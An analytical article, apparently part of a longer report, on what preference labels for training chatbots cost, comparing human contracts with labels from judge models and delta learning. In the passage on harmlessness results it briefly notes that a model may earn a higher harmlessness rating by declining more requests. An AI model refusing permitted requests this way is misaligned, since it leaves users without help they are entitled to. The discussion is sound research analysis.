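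After agreeing guidelines with a supplier, the developer receives labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of this size. Lambert writes that suppliers often discount the first batches to win a customer. A trial order can therefore make the full contract look cheaper than it will be. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A company with lawyers and a large account can make that threat more convincingly than a research group can.

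At $10 a comparison, $500,000 buys 50,000 labels. Collecting them over six weeks means about 8,300 a week, which requires about 70 people working full time if each label takes 20 minutes. Suppliers plan this work weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or programming well in advance. A developer whose model isn't ready on time can't always postpone the work, and labels that it can't use in training straight away tend to become out of date.

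Developers use the first batches mostly to correct the guidelines. A developer that throws out half of the first two batches loses 17% of its labels, and one that throws out both loses 33%. It therefore seems reasonable to assume a loss of 20%, which leaves 40,000 of the 50,000 labels.

A large developer can try one supplier, find that its labels are poor and move to another. A developer with a single contract has already spent its budget by the time it discovers a problem like this. According to The Information, individual teams or researchers at labs such as Anthropic often make their own deals with data startups, while OpenAI has a central team that manages suppliers.

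### What one comparison costs

The $10 figure comes from Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast episode with Lambert, in which one of the hosts used it as a round number. It falls within the range of $5 to $20 that Interconnects gave a year later. Lambert says on the podcast that the cost grows roughly in proportion to the minutes a task takes, and that every extra button on the labeller's screen adds to it. A rough formula is:

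price = (hourly pay × minutes ÷ 60) ÷ share of the price that reaches the labeller

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If other suppliers do the same, a labeller on $20 an hour who spends 20 minutes on a comparison earns $6.67, and the buyer pays $10. If the labeller spends two minutes, the buyer pays $1. An expert on $90 an hour who takes 20 minutes costs the buyer $45.

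This explains most of the difference between published prices. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) puts an ordinary comparison at $0.30 to $0.67, one by a subject expert at $5 to $50, and one by a rare specialist at more than $100. The lowest prices are plausible for two short texts that anyone can judge in a minute or two, but too low for long answers with claims to check. Sarr's figures also exclude project management and quality control, which the article estimates can double or triple the direct cost.

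Buyers also need to know whether a quoted price covers a whole conversation or a single response. Interconnects published a price list from Scale AI but could not tell which its prices covered. If a labeller compares two answers at each of four exchanges in a conversation, a price of $10 per conversation works out at $2.50 per label. But those four labels are worth less than four from separate conversations, because they share a topic and a labeller.

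Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale, according to *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of a technology talk show.

### Ways to spend half a million dollars

Volume is the simplest thing to buy, but the same budget may also have to cover several labellers for each pair, or enough labels in each of several languages. The table assumes a 20% loss throughout.

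| Price per label | Labels bought | Usable labels | Pairs, with three labels each | Usable labels per language, with five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100,000 | 80,000 | about 26,700 | 16,000 |
| $10 | 50,000 | 40,000 | about 13,300 | 8,000 |
| $20 | 25,000 | 20,000 | about 6,700 | 4,000 |
| $50 (experts) | 10,000 | 8,000 | about 2,700 | 1,600 |

A developer that wanted three experts for every pair in each of five languages could afford about 530 pairs per language.

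Whether better labellers are worth their price depends on how hard the questions are. If a labeller picks the better answer with probability p and makes mistakes at random, the mistakes shrink any real difference in the labels to 2p − 1 times its true size. Detecting a slight preference then takes 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels as it would with perfect labellers. That is about 3.8 times as many when p is 0.755, the accuracy implied by the agreement rate in Anthropic's 2022 data, and about 1.6 times as many when p is 0.89.

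One better label therefore replaces about 2.3 ordinary ones. It is worth buying at twice the price but not at five times, because even a perfect label would replace only 3.8 ordinary ones.

Experts can be cheaper than general labellers for questions that most people can't judge. If general labellers are right 60% of the time about two answers in organic chemistry and chemists are right 90% of the time, one chemist's label replaces 16 of theirs. At $50 a label, the chemist is cheaper than general labellers at $5, whose 16 labels would cost $80. Experts have a further advantage if general labellers share a mistake, such as preferring the more confident answer.

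Labels need to be collected in repeated rounds to stay up to date as the model changes, and these rounds are the hardest thing to afford. Lambert told Latent Space that the first batch isn't really useful for training by the time the fifth arrives, though he added that nobody really knows how fast the value falls. If a developer splits 40,000 usable labels evenly across five versions of the model, each version gets 8,000.

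### What Meta bought for Llama 2

Meta's purchase of preference labels for Llama 2, a 2023 model, is among the best documented of the large purchases. Labellers chose the better of two answers and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta varied the answers by sampling from different versions of the model with different amounts of randomness. Labels arrived weekly, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chatbot, according to Interconnects' *Llama 2*. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with different guidelines for each.

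The 14 rounds of collection averaged 100,000 comparisons each, for a total of 1.4 million. A small developer's 40,000 usable labels would cover less than half of an average round.

Meta didn't say what it paid, and outside estimates differ by a factor of more than 80.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, first version | about $25 million | Preference labels at market rates |
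| Interconnects, corrected | about $8 million | Preference labels |
| Lambert on Latent Space | $6–8 million or more | Preference labels |
| Interconnects, 2025 | $10–20 million | All training after pretraining, including staff |
| Sarr | $300,000–670,000 | Labelling alone, for one million pairs |

Lambert lowered his first estimate because he had confused conversations with comparisons. He explains in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* that each prompt led to about four exchanges and he had forgotten to divide by that number. The correction is rough, since he gives the error as a factor of two in one place and four in another. Eight million dollars works out at $5.70 per comparison, near the bottom of the range he later published.

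Sarr's estimate is low because Sarr priced Meta's long conversations as if they were quick judgements. Even tripling the upper figure to cover overheads gives only $2 million. The corrected estimates seem much closer to the truth, although Lambert pointed out that Meta probably also bought other data and threw some away.

### What large developers spend now

The latest figures are much larger, but none of them separates preference labels from other work. According to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and expected this to reach $8 billion by 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million a year, an amount OpenAI expected to fall. The two figures may not conflict,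 because the larger one includes environments and the smaller one may include licences for published text.

Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, according to a September 2025 report cited by Epoch AI. Mercor, a data supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子. Developers of foundation models paid 91% of that, or about $560 million.

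Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. The six largest spend roughly $500 million a year with them, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which took the figure from Forbes. The evidence is thin, because Forbes got the figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If the figure is about right, the six spend an average of $83 million each, more than 160 times the cost of a small contract.

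Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the 2024 revenue of suppliers such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox with the reported compute cost of that year's leading models. The revenue was about 3.1 times as high. This ratio overstates the cost of labelling relative to compute, because it counts all of the suppliers' revenue but only the final training run of each model. Developers also pay for experiments and failed runs, and Lambert told Latent Space that they may do tens or hundreds of runs for each one they report.

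### Do more labels make a better model?

Meta found that its reward models improved as labels accumulated, and that better reward models let it train better chatbots. In its paper, Meta calls reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the chatbot's final performance. But as the number of labels grew from week to week, the answers being labeled also came from newer versions of the model, so Meta's results don't show whether a small developer should buy 40,000 labels at once or 8,000 at a time.

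The returns also diminish. As Llama 2 improved, Meta's labellers saw less and less difference between the two answers they were comparing. If 90% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the majority of three labels will be right at least 95% of the time. If only 60% prefer A, the same reliability takes about 65 labels. A reward model also learns from similar pairs, so a developer doesn't need 65 labels for every pair, but each label on two nearly equal answers still gives the model less information and costs at least as much.

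Even with more than a million comparisons, Meta's reward models agreed with labellers only 65 to 70% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 80 to 90% on pairs where the labeller marked one answer as significantly better. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the labels.

The quality of example answers mattered a great deal in Meta's supervised fine-tuning. Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got better results from 27,540 that it had commissioned. Examples from different suppliers also led to markedly different model performance. Both findings are about written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

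The cost also depends on the kind of value a developer wants to change. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove one difference in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. At $5 to $20 each, those comparisons would cost $500,000 to $2 million.

According to 虎嗅网, Chinese developers have only recently begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to test models with and without it, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor. A small developer can run the same test on its first batches, but it needs a training setup that already works. Otherwise it won't know whether a bad result comes from the labels or the setup.

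### What open developers did

OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, avoided paying for labels by asking volunteers to write and rate messages. Thousands of people took part, and the project published the results. Lambert told Latent Space that open projects like it probably ended up with many bad answers in their preference data, whereas he thinks companies like OpenAI have learned to compare good answers with other good ones.

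Hugging Face had the same problem with data it paid for. Its team rushed to start a contract while its models were still weak, and in many pairs both answers were bad. Lambert says the team didn't know whether it could use the data. Interconnects later wrote that the team had "failed on a small paid data contract". More money would have helped only partly, because the team's training setup wasn't ready either.

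Later research suggests that pairs of poor answers can still be useful. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an experiment with a model that scored 76.0% on a test of school mathematics. Training it to imitate a weaker model's answers lowered its score to 46.4%. Training it with DPO on pairs of weak answers, one better than the other, raised the score to 81.5%. The model could learn from the difference between the two answers even though it could already do better than both. This works only if the label correctly identifies the better answer, and labellers may struggle to choose between two answers that are bad in different ways.

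NVIDIA had far more money than either group and published the data it bought. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons, almost exactly the number of usable labels the $500,000 budget would buy at $10 each. At $5 to $20 each, that many would cost between $200,000 and $810,000, not counting any unusable labels. NVIDIA probably paid near the top of that range or more, since it used specialists for some of the work.

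The Allen Institute for AI bought no human data for Tülu 3, yet Interconnects still puts the project's cost at more than $1 million. A small contract for human labels would have raised that by as much as 50%, and the team would have had to collect the labels on a fixed schedule. An AI model can supply a label for less than a cent, so the team's decision isn't surprising. Lambert says many new teams also forgo human data and rely on AI feedback or on reward models trained by others.

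### Why so little human preference data is open

According to the 2026 version of Lambert's textbook, no developer of an open model has both published all its human preference labels and explained how it collected them. Meta published Llama 2's weights but not the labels, and Tülu 3's developer bought no human labels.

The textbook names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent ones released for models, but doesn't treat them as an exception. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the same material, Lambert says that "very few" open models meet the standard and calls HelpSteer the best example. The lecture's softer wording seems more accurate, because NVIDIA published the HelpSteer comparisons along with papers on how labellers made them, and OpenAssistant had released both data and models in 2023. Neither release includes everything an outsider would need to repeat the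 collection, such as every answer supervisors gave to labellers' questions, but few datasets in any field do.

Developers are also short of labels on their own models' answers. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, which anyone can use, has 233,319 comparisons by paid people. At $5 to $20 each, they would cost between $1.2 million and $4.7 million. But those labels are on answers that another developer's model wrote, and the researchers chose the prompts and answers to study differences in values. A developer can't download the labels it needs to correct its own chatbot's habits.

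Existing free labels can replace some of the early batches that a developer would otherwise pay for and discard. Meta trained its first reward models for Llama 2 on open data and used them to produce answers for its suppliers' early batches. It kept the open data in later training because it saw no harm in doing so. Meta's own reward models were better than GPT-4 at picking the better answer, but reward models trained only on open data were not.

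Contracts keep a lot of other data private. Default terms often forbid publication, but a buyer can ask to change them before signing. Hugging Face commissioned No Robots, a set of example answers written by people, and then published it. A supplier that hopes to sell similar data to the next customer has little reason to allow publication, and a small buyer has little to offer in exchange, except perhaps credit in a widely read release.

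Meta did not publish its Llama labels, but Lambert guessed that 20 to 40% of them would be useful to other developers. That is 280,000 to 560,000 comparisons, or 7 to 14 times as many usable labels as a small contract provides.

### Which gaps come from the labelling budget?

Developers of open models have very different budgets. Meta, NVIDIA and large Chinese companies such as Alibaba have published model weights and can pay for as much human data as they think worthwhile. If one of their models does worse than a closed one, a lack of money for labels is unlikely to be the reason. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, has much less to spend.

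NVIDIA could afford human preference data, but it replaced much of it with synthetic data for an earlier Nemotron model. Interconnects reported that people generally didn't consider the result as strong as Meta's model. This is only weak evidence about the effect of human labels, because the two models also differed in their pretraining.

Interconnects estimates that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million on post-training for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, with a similar amount of preference data for each. Most of the increase must therefore have gone to other things, including larger models and a team of about 200 people. A research group given Meta's labels for free would still have lacked the staff to make full use of them.

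For the fully open developers, the budget probably mattered most in 2023 and 2024. Closed developers were then training their models with many rounds of RLHF, as Interconnects notes in a 2026 outline of changes in training recipes, while open recipes usually had one stage of DPO. A post announcing the Allen Institute's model, *Tülu 3*, says that open recipes had used up the available knowledge and resources. UltraFeedback was arguably still the best preference dataset open developers had a year after it first proved useful. Money for repeated rounds of human labels could plausibly have narrowed the gap with closed developers, particularly in tone, style and judgement, where no automatic check exists.

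Gaps in mathematics and programming are harder to blame on preference labels. Since DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, developers have trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* describes preference labels as an expensive bottleneck that this method avoids, so that a developer can improve a model by adding computing power. Zhu and Kang put the computing cost of training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about $500,000. The same money would have bought one small contract for labels. The figure excludes earlier work on the model, so a developer starting from scratch would need much more.

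Checkable problems can also depend on human work. Zhu and Kang estimate that having people prepare MiniMax-M1's 140,000 training problems would have cost $14 million at $100 each. The $100 figure is an assumption, and the developer may have paid far less by collecting existing problems or having a model write them. Newer kinds of human data can cost more than preference labels. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have offered 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user worked through a task, according to 虎嗅网. At those prices, $500,000 buys about 1,100 to 3,400 records.

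The labelling budget also limits a developer's ability to check how suppliers differ on disputed topics. Mathematics and programming scores don't measure these differences. At $10 a label, the 15,600 labels needed to compare two suppliers on 20 disputed topics would cost $156,000, nearly a third of a small developer's contract. A developer that skips the check may publish a model that does well on every public test without knowing which side the model takes on those topics.

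## How well do labels from a stronger model replace human ones?

A developer that can't afford weeks of human labelling can ask another AI model, usually a stronger one, which of two answers is better. This model is called a judge model, and its choice is called a synthetic label. In published comparisons on everyday chat and summaries, models trained on synthetic labels do about as well as models trained on human ones. However, the best-known comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and judge models scored part of them.

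### How a judge model makes a preference label

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) described a method that several open developers later adapted. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and had each write an answer. They also gave the models different instructions on how to behave, to make the answers more varied.

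GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers described what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four answers at once, and asked for a reason with each score.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (*Zephyr*, 2023) turned these scores into pairs by matching the answer with the highest average against a random lower one. Using a random answer instead of the worst one made the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

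Zephyr started as Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model. The team fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 and then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, and nobody paid human labellers. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10. Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained on a large set of human labels that Meta bought, scored 6.86. GPT-4, which had also labelled Zephyr's training data, gave both scores.

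None of the answers in UltraFeedback came from Zephyr itself. The Allen Institute for AI tried to correct this in Tülu 3. For some prompts, the model in training wrote one answer and a different model wrote the other, according to the technical report, *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o scored the answers on the same four aspects. Including this on-policy data gave better results than using only other models' answers, although only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (7%) in the 8B model's final mix were listed as on-policy.

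The team also found that adding new prompts to such a dataset helped, but adding more pairs from the same prompts didn't. 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback worked about as well as 64,000. The choice of judge model made little difference. Five judges labelled answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the team trained a model on each set of labels. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 57.2 with those of the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and 56.6 with those of the smaller Llama 3.1 70B.

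### What 40,000 synthetic labels cost

To compare two answers, a judge model takes about 1,500 tokens of input (the prompt, both answers and the criteria) and writes about 300 tokens of output (a short reason and a verdict). Producing 40,000 labels therefore takes about 60 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens. The table shows the cost at two assumed prices.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Input | Output | Total | Per label |
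|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 input, $10 output | $120 | $120 | $240 | 0.6 cents |
| $10 input, $50 output | $600 | $600 | $1,200 | 3 cents |

The $500,000 human contract yields about the same number of usable labels, so the human ones cost roughly 400 to 2,100 times as much.

Real projects spend more than the table suggests because they collect more than one judgment per pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that GPT-4o annotation for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents for each of the 8B model's pairs. At $10 each, the same number of human labels would have cost $2.7 million.

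AI labels were also cheaper in earlier estimates. *HRLAIF* (2024), which describes a method for improving AI feedback, reports that labelling nine answers to one prompt cost 0.32 yuan with GPT-3.5, while having three people label a single pair of answers cost 6.3 yuan. Nine answers can form 36 pairs.

Inexpensive labels from a model solve several problems that a small developer has with human contracts. If its criteria turn out to be ambiguous, the developer can rewrite them and relabel everything for a few hundred dollars. It can also afford fresh labels for each new version of its model. Five rounds of 40,000 labels would cost $1,200 at the lower price. The developer also doesn't have to book annotators weeks ahead.

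### Human and synthetic labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels on the same pairs of responses. People had already labelled the pairs for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. A large PaLM 2 model then labelled them again. The researchers trained one set of reward models on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They used both sets to train copies of a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results.

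| What human evaluators judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators directly compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels, they preferred those trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither result differs significantly from a tie.

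The 12-point lead on harmlessness is statistically significant. One possible reason for the lead is that the judge model labeled more consistently than people did. The human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, where crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. But the evaluators rated the replies only for harm, so a model that declined more requests could have earned a higher rating without being more useful.

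Lee and colleagues also found that the judge's labels matched the human ones on 78% of the summary pairs, and they compared this with an estimated 73 to 77% agreement among people on that dataset. The comparison favours the judge, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. On the dialogue tasks, where the researchers didn't filter the pairs this way, the highest agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

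A model that labels fairly poorly can still be useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched human labels on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, yet when a model was trained on its labels, people preferred that model's summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time. Random errors by human or model labelers partly cancel out in a reward model.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared 14 public preference datasets by training the same 13B model on each with DPO. UltraFeedback did best, with an average score of 61.0 across six categories of benchmark. The best human-labelled dataset reached 58.1. The lead looks different without the categories for instruction-following and truthfulness:

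| Training data | Who labelled it | Pairs | Average of all six categories | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | 60.6 |

UltraFeedback beats HelpSteer by only 0.4 points on knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety, although it has more than six times as many pairs. Most of its advantage is in chat skills, and two of the three instruction-following tests use a judge model to pick the winner.

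The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the labeller. The closest match comes from AlpacaFarm, which collected labels from both people and GPT-4. Training on its human labels gave a score of 56.2, and training on its GPT-4 labels, which covered twice as many pairs, gave 56.9. The starting model already scored 56.8, so neither set changed the score much.

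Current judge models are far better than PaLM 2 or the original GPT-4, but they also have to judge much better answers, in which mistakes are harder to find. These results therefore can't establish how human and model labels compare today.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

A developer can combine human and model labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model labels the whole dataset from written instructions, and a reward model learns from those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores on the same data helps identify the pairs that are hard to label. People label those pairs, and the process repeats. The method reportedly matches the accuracy of a fully human-labelled dataset with 6 to 7% of the human work.

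For 40,000 pairs, that would mean 2,400 to 2,800 human labels, or $24,000 to $28,000 at $10 each. If experts provided them at $50 each, they would cost at most $140,000.

Choosing the right pairs seems essential. Lee and colleagues tried combining human and AI labels and got no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. Selection by a reward model can also miss the judge's consistent mistakes, because the reward model will learn them as rules and the affected pairs may not look difficult.

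### Delta learning: using the gap between two models

Some methods produce preference pairs without any judge. Geng and colleagues propose the simplest one, in which a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt and the larger model's answer is always labeled as better. They call this delta learning because the training signal is the difference between the two answers.

Both answers in a preference pair can be worse than what the trained model already writes, as in the school mathematics experiment that Geng and Lambert describe. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a small Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The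 model had learned to add headings and went far past the number in either example. This effect is useful when the preferred answer is more correct, but harmful when the answers differ in a habit of style.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for a simple classifier. They measure a model's strength as α, the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones, which gives it an accuracy of 1 − arccos(α)/π. The condition for improvement can be written as:

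(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) > α_0 × s

Here α_0 is the strength of the model in training, α_c and α_r are the strengths of the better and worse teachers, and s measures how far the teachers' differences in error line up with the errors of the model in training. Suppose the three strengths are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the model improves as long as s is below 0.09, even though both teachers are weaker. In a model with very many parameters, unrelated errors rarely line up, so s is usually close to zero. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be less independent.

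The researchers then tested the method on the 8B Tülu 3 model, starting from the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They replaced GPT-4o's labels and the strong models' answers with pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9.

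The gap between the models matters more than the quality of the better one, up to a point. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B Qwen model with the 14B or 32B one made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid answers better than its own.

#### Olmo 3 and the doubts about a single pair

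The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in Olmo 3, its next family of fully open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports that the last stage improved them more when DPO came before it. The DPO data for the 7B model pair reasoning by Qwen3-32B with reasoning by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. This removes the judge, but the developer still depends on other companies' models. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model trailed Qwen3-32B.

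Another team reused this dataset for Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had not done so with a conventional model. The team fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance work across the parts of the network, which suggests that even a cheap dataset can require skilled staff to use.

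Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, raise a more basic objection. If the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts the label. For a habit that appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's, someone who looked only at that habit would guess the label correctly with probability:

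accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the "better" answer 75% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. Overall averages can also hide the bias. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of chat answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both subjects, headings don't predict the label overall, but they predict it 80% of the time within each subject.

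To test this, the researchers took a dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, kept the prompts, and had fixed pairs of models write new answers, without a judge. They trained six chat models separately on the original data and on answers from one pair, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. All six improved on average with the original data. With the Qwen3 pair, three got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less. The original data raised the average score of a seventh model, OLMo 2 1B, by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by a mean of 0.14 points across the pairs tested. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

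These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data on a 7B and an 8B model. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller or older models and used different pairs, and either difference could explain the gap. A developer can try both kinds of data for little money and keep whichever works. Taking answers from several models with different tendencies looks safer than taking them from two.

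### Letting a program decide

For math problems, a program can check each answer against the known solution, and a correct answer paired with an incorrect one makes a preference pair. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a similar method for instructions. The developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks for a goldfish poem without that condition. The developer then pairs the two poems as answers to the full request, with the first as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one.

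The Tülu 3 team used several such methods. Nearly 20,000 pairs made by breaking one condition in a request clearly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions, but similar sets for mathematics and programming didn't improve those skills.

One of the team's tests also shows how much a judge can miss. The team had GPT-4o pick the best of four answers to each of more than 66,000 prompts with conditions that a program could check. Only about 26,000 of the chosen answers, or 39%, met the conditions. The other 61% isn't GPT-4o's error rate, because all four answers may have failed for some prompts. Filtering out the failures improved instruction-following by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the team put the unfiltered set into its 8B mix.

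### What judge models get wrong

Judge models have some of the same biases as hurried labellers. Curci and colleagues cite recent research showing that judge models are swayed by length and formatting, and that they favour answers similar to what they would write themselves. That last bias matters if the judge's own family of models also wrote some of the answers, as in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 both wrote and rated answers.

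The order of the answers also affects the labels, especially with small judges. Lee and colleagues handled this by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results. If a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label becomes 60%. This doubles the cost, but it is still small.

Reversing the order of the two answers doesn't correct a judge model's bias toward longer ones. The Tülu 3 team used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability terms by its number of tokens, which reduces the reward for length alone. A judge model's bias toward its own style is harder to remove, because a developer can't easily separate style from quality.

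Asking the same judge repeatedly is also much less useful than asking several people, because one model will often repeat the same errors, while errors vary more from person to person. When Lee and colleagues had the judge reason through each pair several times and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human labels went down.

This is most serious for questions that the judge can't answer. *HRLAIF* found its basic AI labels significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Adding steps for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and increased the cost from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per prompt. No such fix exists for a legal opinion or a treatment plan. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

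The human labels in these experiments come mostly from crowdworkers and students, so high agreement with them is also weak evidence that a judge model can answer cultural questions, such as whether a condolence message would be tactful in Jakarta or Lagos.

### Which gains survive human evaluation?

Many of the benchmarks behind these results use a judge model to score answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval both use GPT-4, so a model that learned GPT-4's preferences has an advantage. This advantage can decide a close comparison. Delta learning's lead over the original Tülu 3 data, 63.4 to 63.0, comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. Both average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks.

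Overlap between training and test questions is another problem. UltraFeedback included the questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of truthfulness. Zephyr's developers trained the model on UltraFeedback and then reported its TruthfulQA score. The Tülu 3 team removed those questions.

Cui and colleagues trained a 13B model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model built partly from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of OpenAI's models. To check the gains, the researchers had three students judge a sample of the same comparisons. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model on the 266 pairs left after the researchers dropped those on which all three students disagreed.

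| Test | OpenAI model it faced | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| Average | | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

The averages for GPT-4 and people are close only because differences of 11 and 15 points in opposite directions nearly cancel out. On UltraChat, people still preferred the trained model to its opponent (46.3% to 34.1%, with the rest ties), but by a much smaller margin than either AI judge reported. GPT-4 was too harsh on reasoning questions, where an expert's check of the correct answers gave results close to the students' verdicts.

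This comparison was with other companies' models, so it doesn't show how much of the win rate came from the synthetic labels. Lee and colleagues' experiment does isolate that effect. People clearly preferred the trained models' summaries and helpful replies to the starting model's, and this preference remained after the researchers adjusted for the trained models' longer answers.

Other gains don't depend on anyone's taste. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data raised the 8B model's score on a hard mathematics test from 31.2 to 42.6, and its score for following checkable instructions from 71.3 to 80.4. The evidence for better tone or judgement in long conversations is weaker, because it comes mainly from scores given by GPT-4 and similar models.

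A small developer can afford to check such claims for its own model. If people compare 400 pairs of answers, each with one from before training and one from after, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement if the newer answers win 57% of the time. At $10 a comparison, this costs $4,000, less than 1% of the price of the human contract.

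## Whose values do synthetic labels carry?

A judge model compares answers by the criteria in its prompt. Where the criteria leave room for choice, its verdict depends on its own developer's rules, the people who labelled its training data, and its pretraining. A developer that pays a few hundred dollars for 40,000 synthetic labels therefore also adopts other people's decisions, often without being able to inspect them.

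In Zephyr's case, this chain has two steps. GPT-4 was trained on labels from OpenAI's labellers, and Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. Although the four criteria GPT-4 applied are public, outsiders cannot read the human labels it was trained on.

Some of a judge's leanings come from the pretrained model it is built on rather than from labellers. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favoured "Freedom" and those built on Gemma favoured "Love", and traced the difference to the pretrained models, before any preference training. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models also ranked moral words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If these rankings reflected values, they should reverse when the question is about the worst thing ever.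 They did for care, but not for authority, loyalty or sanctity, so the evidence on those three is weaker.

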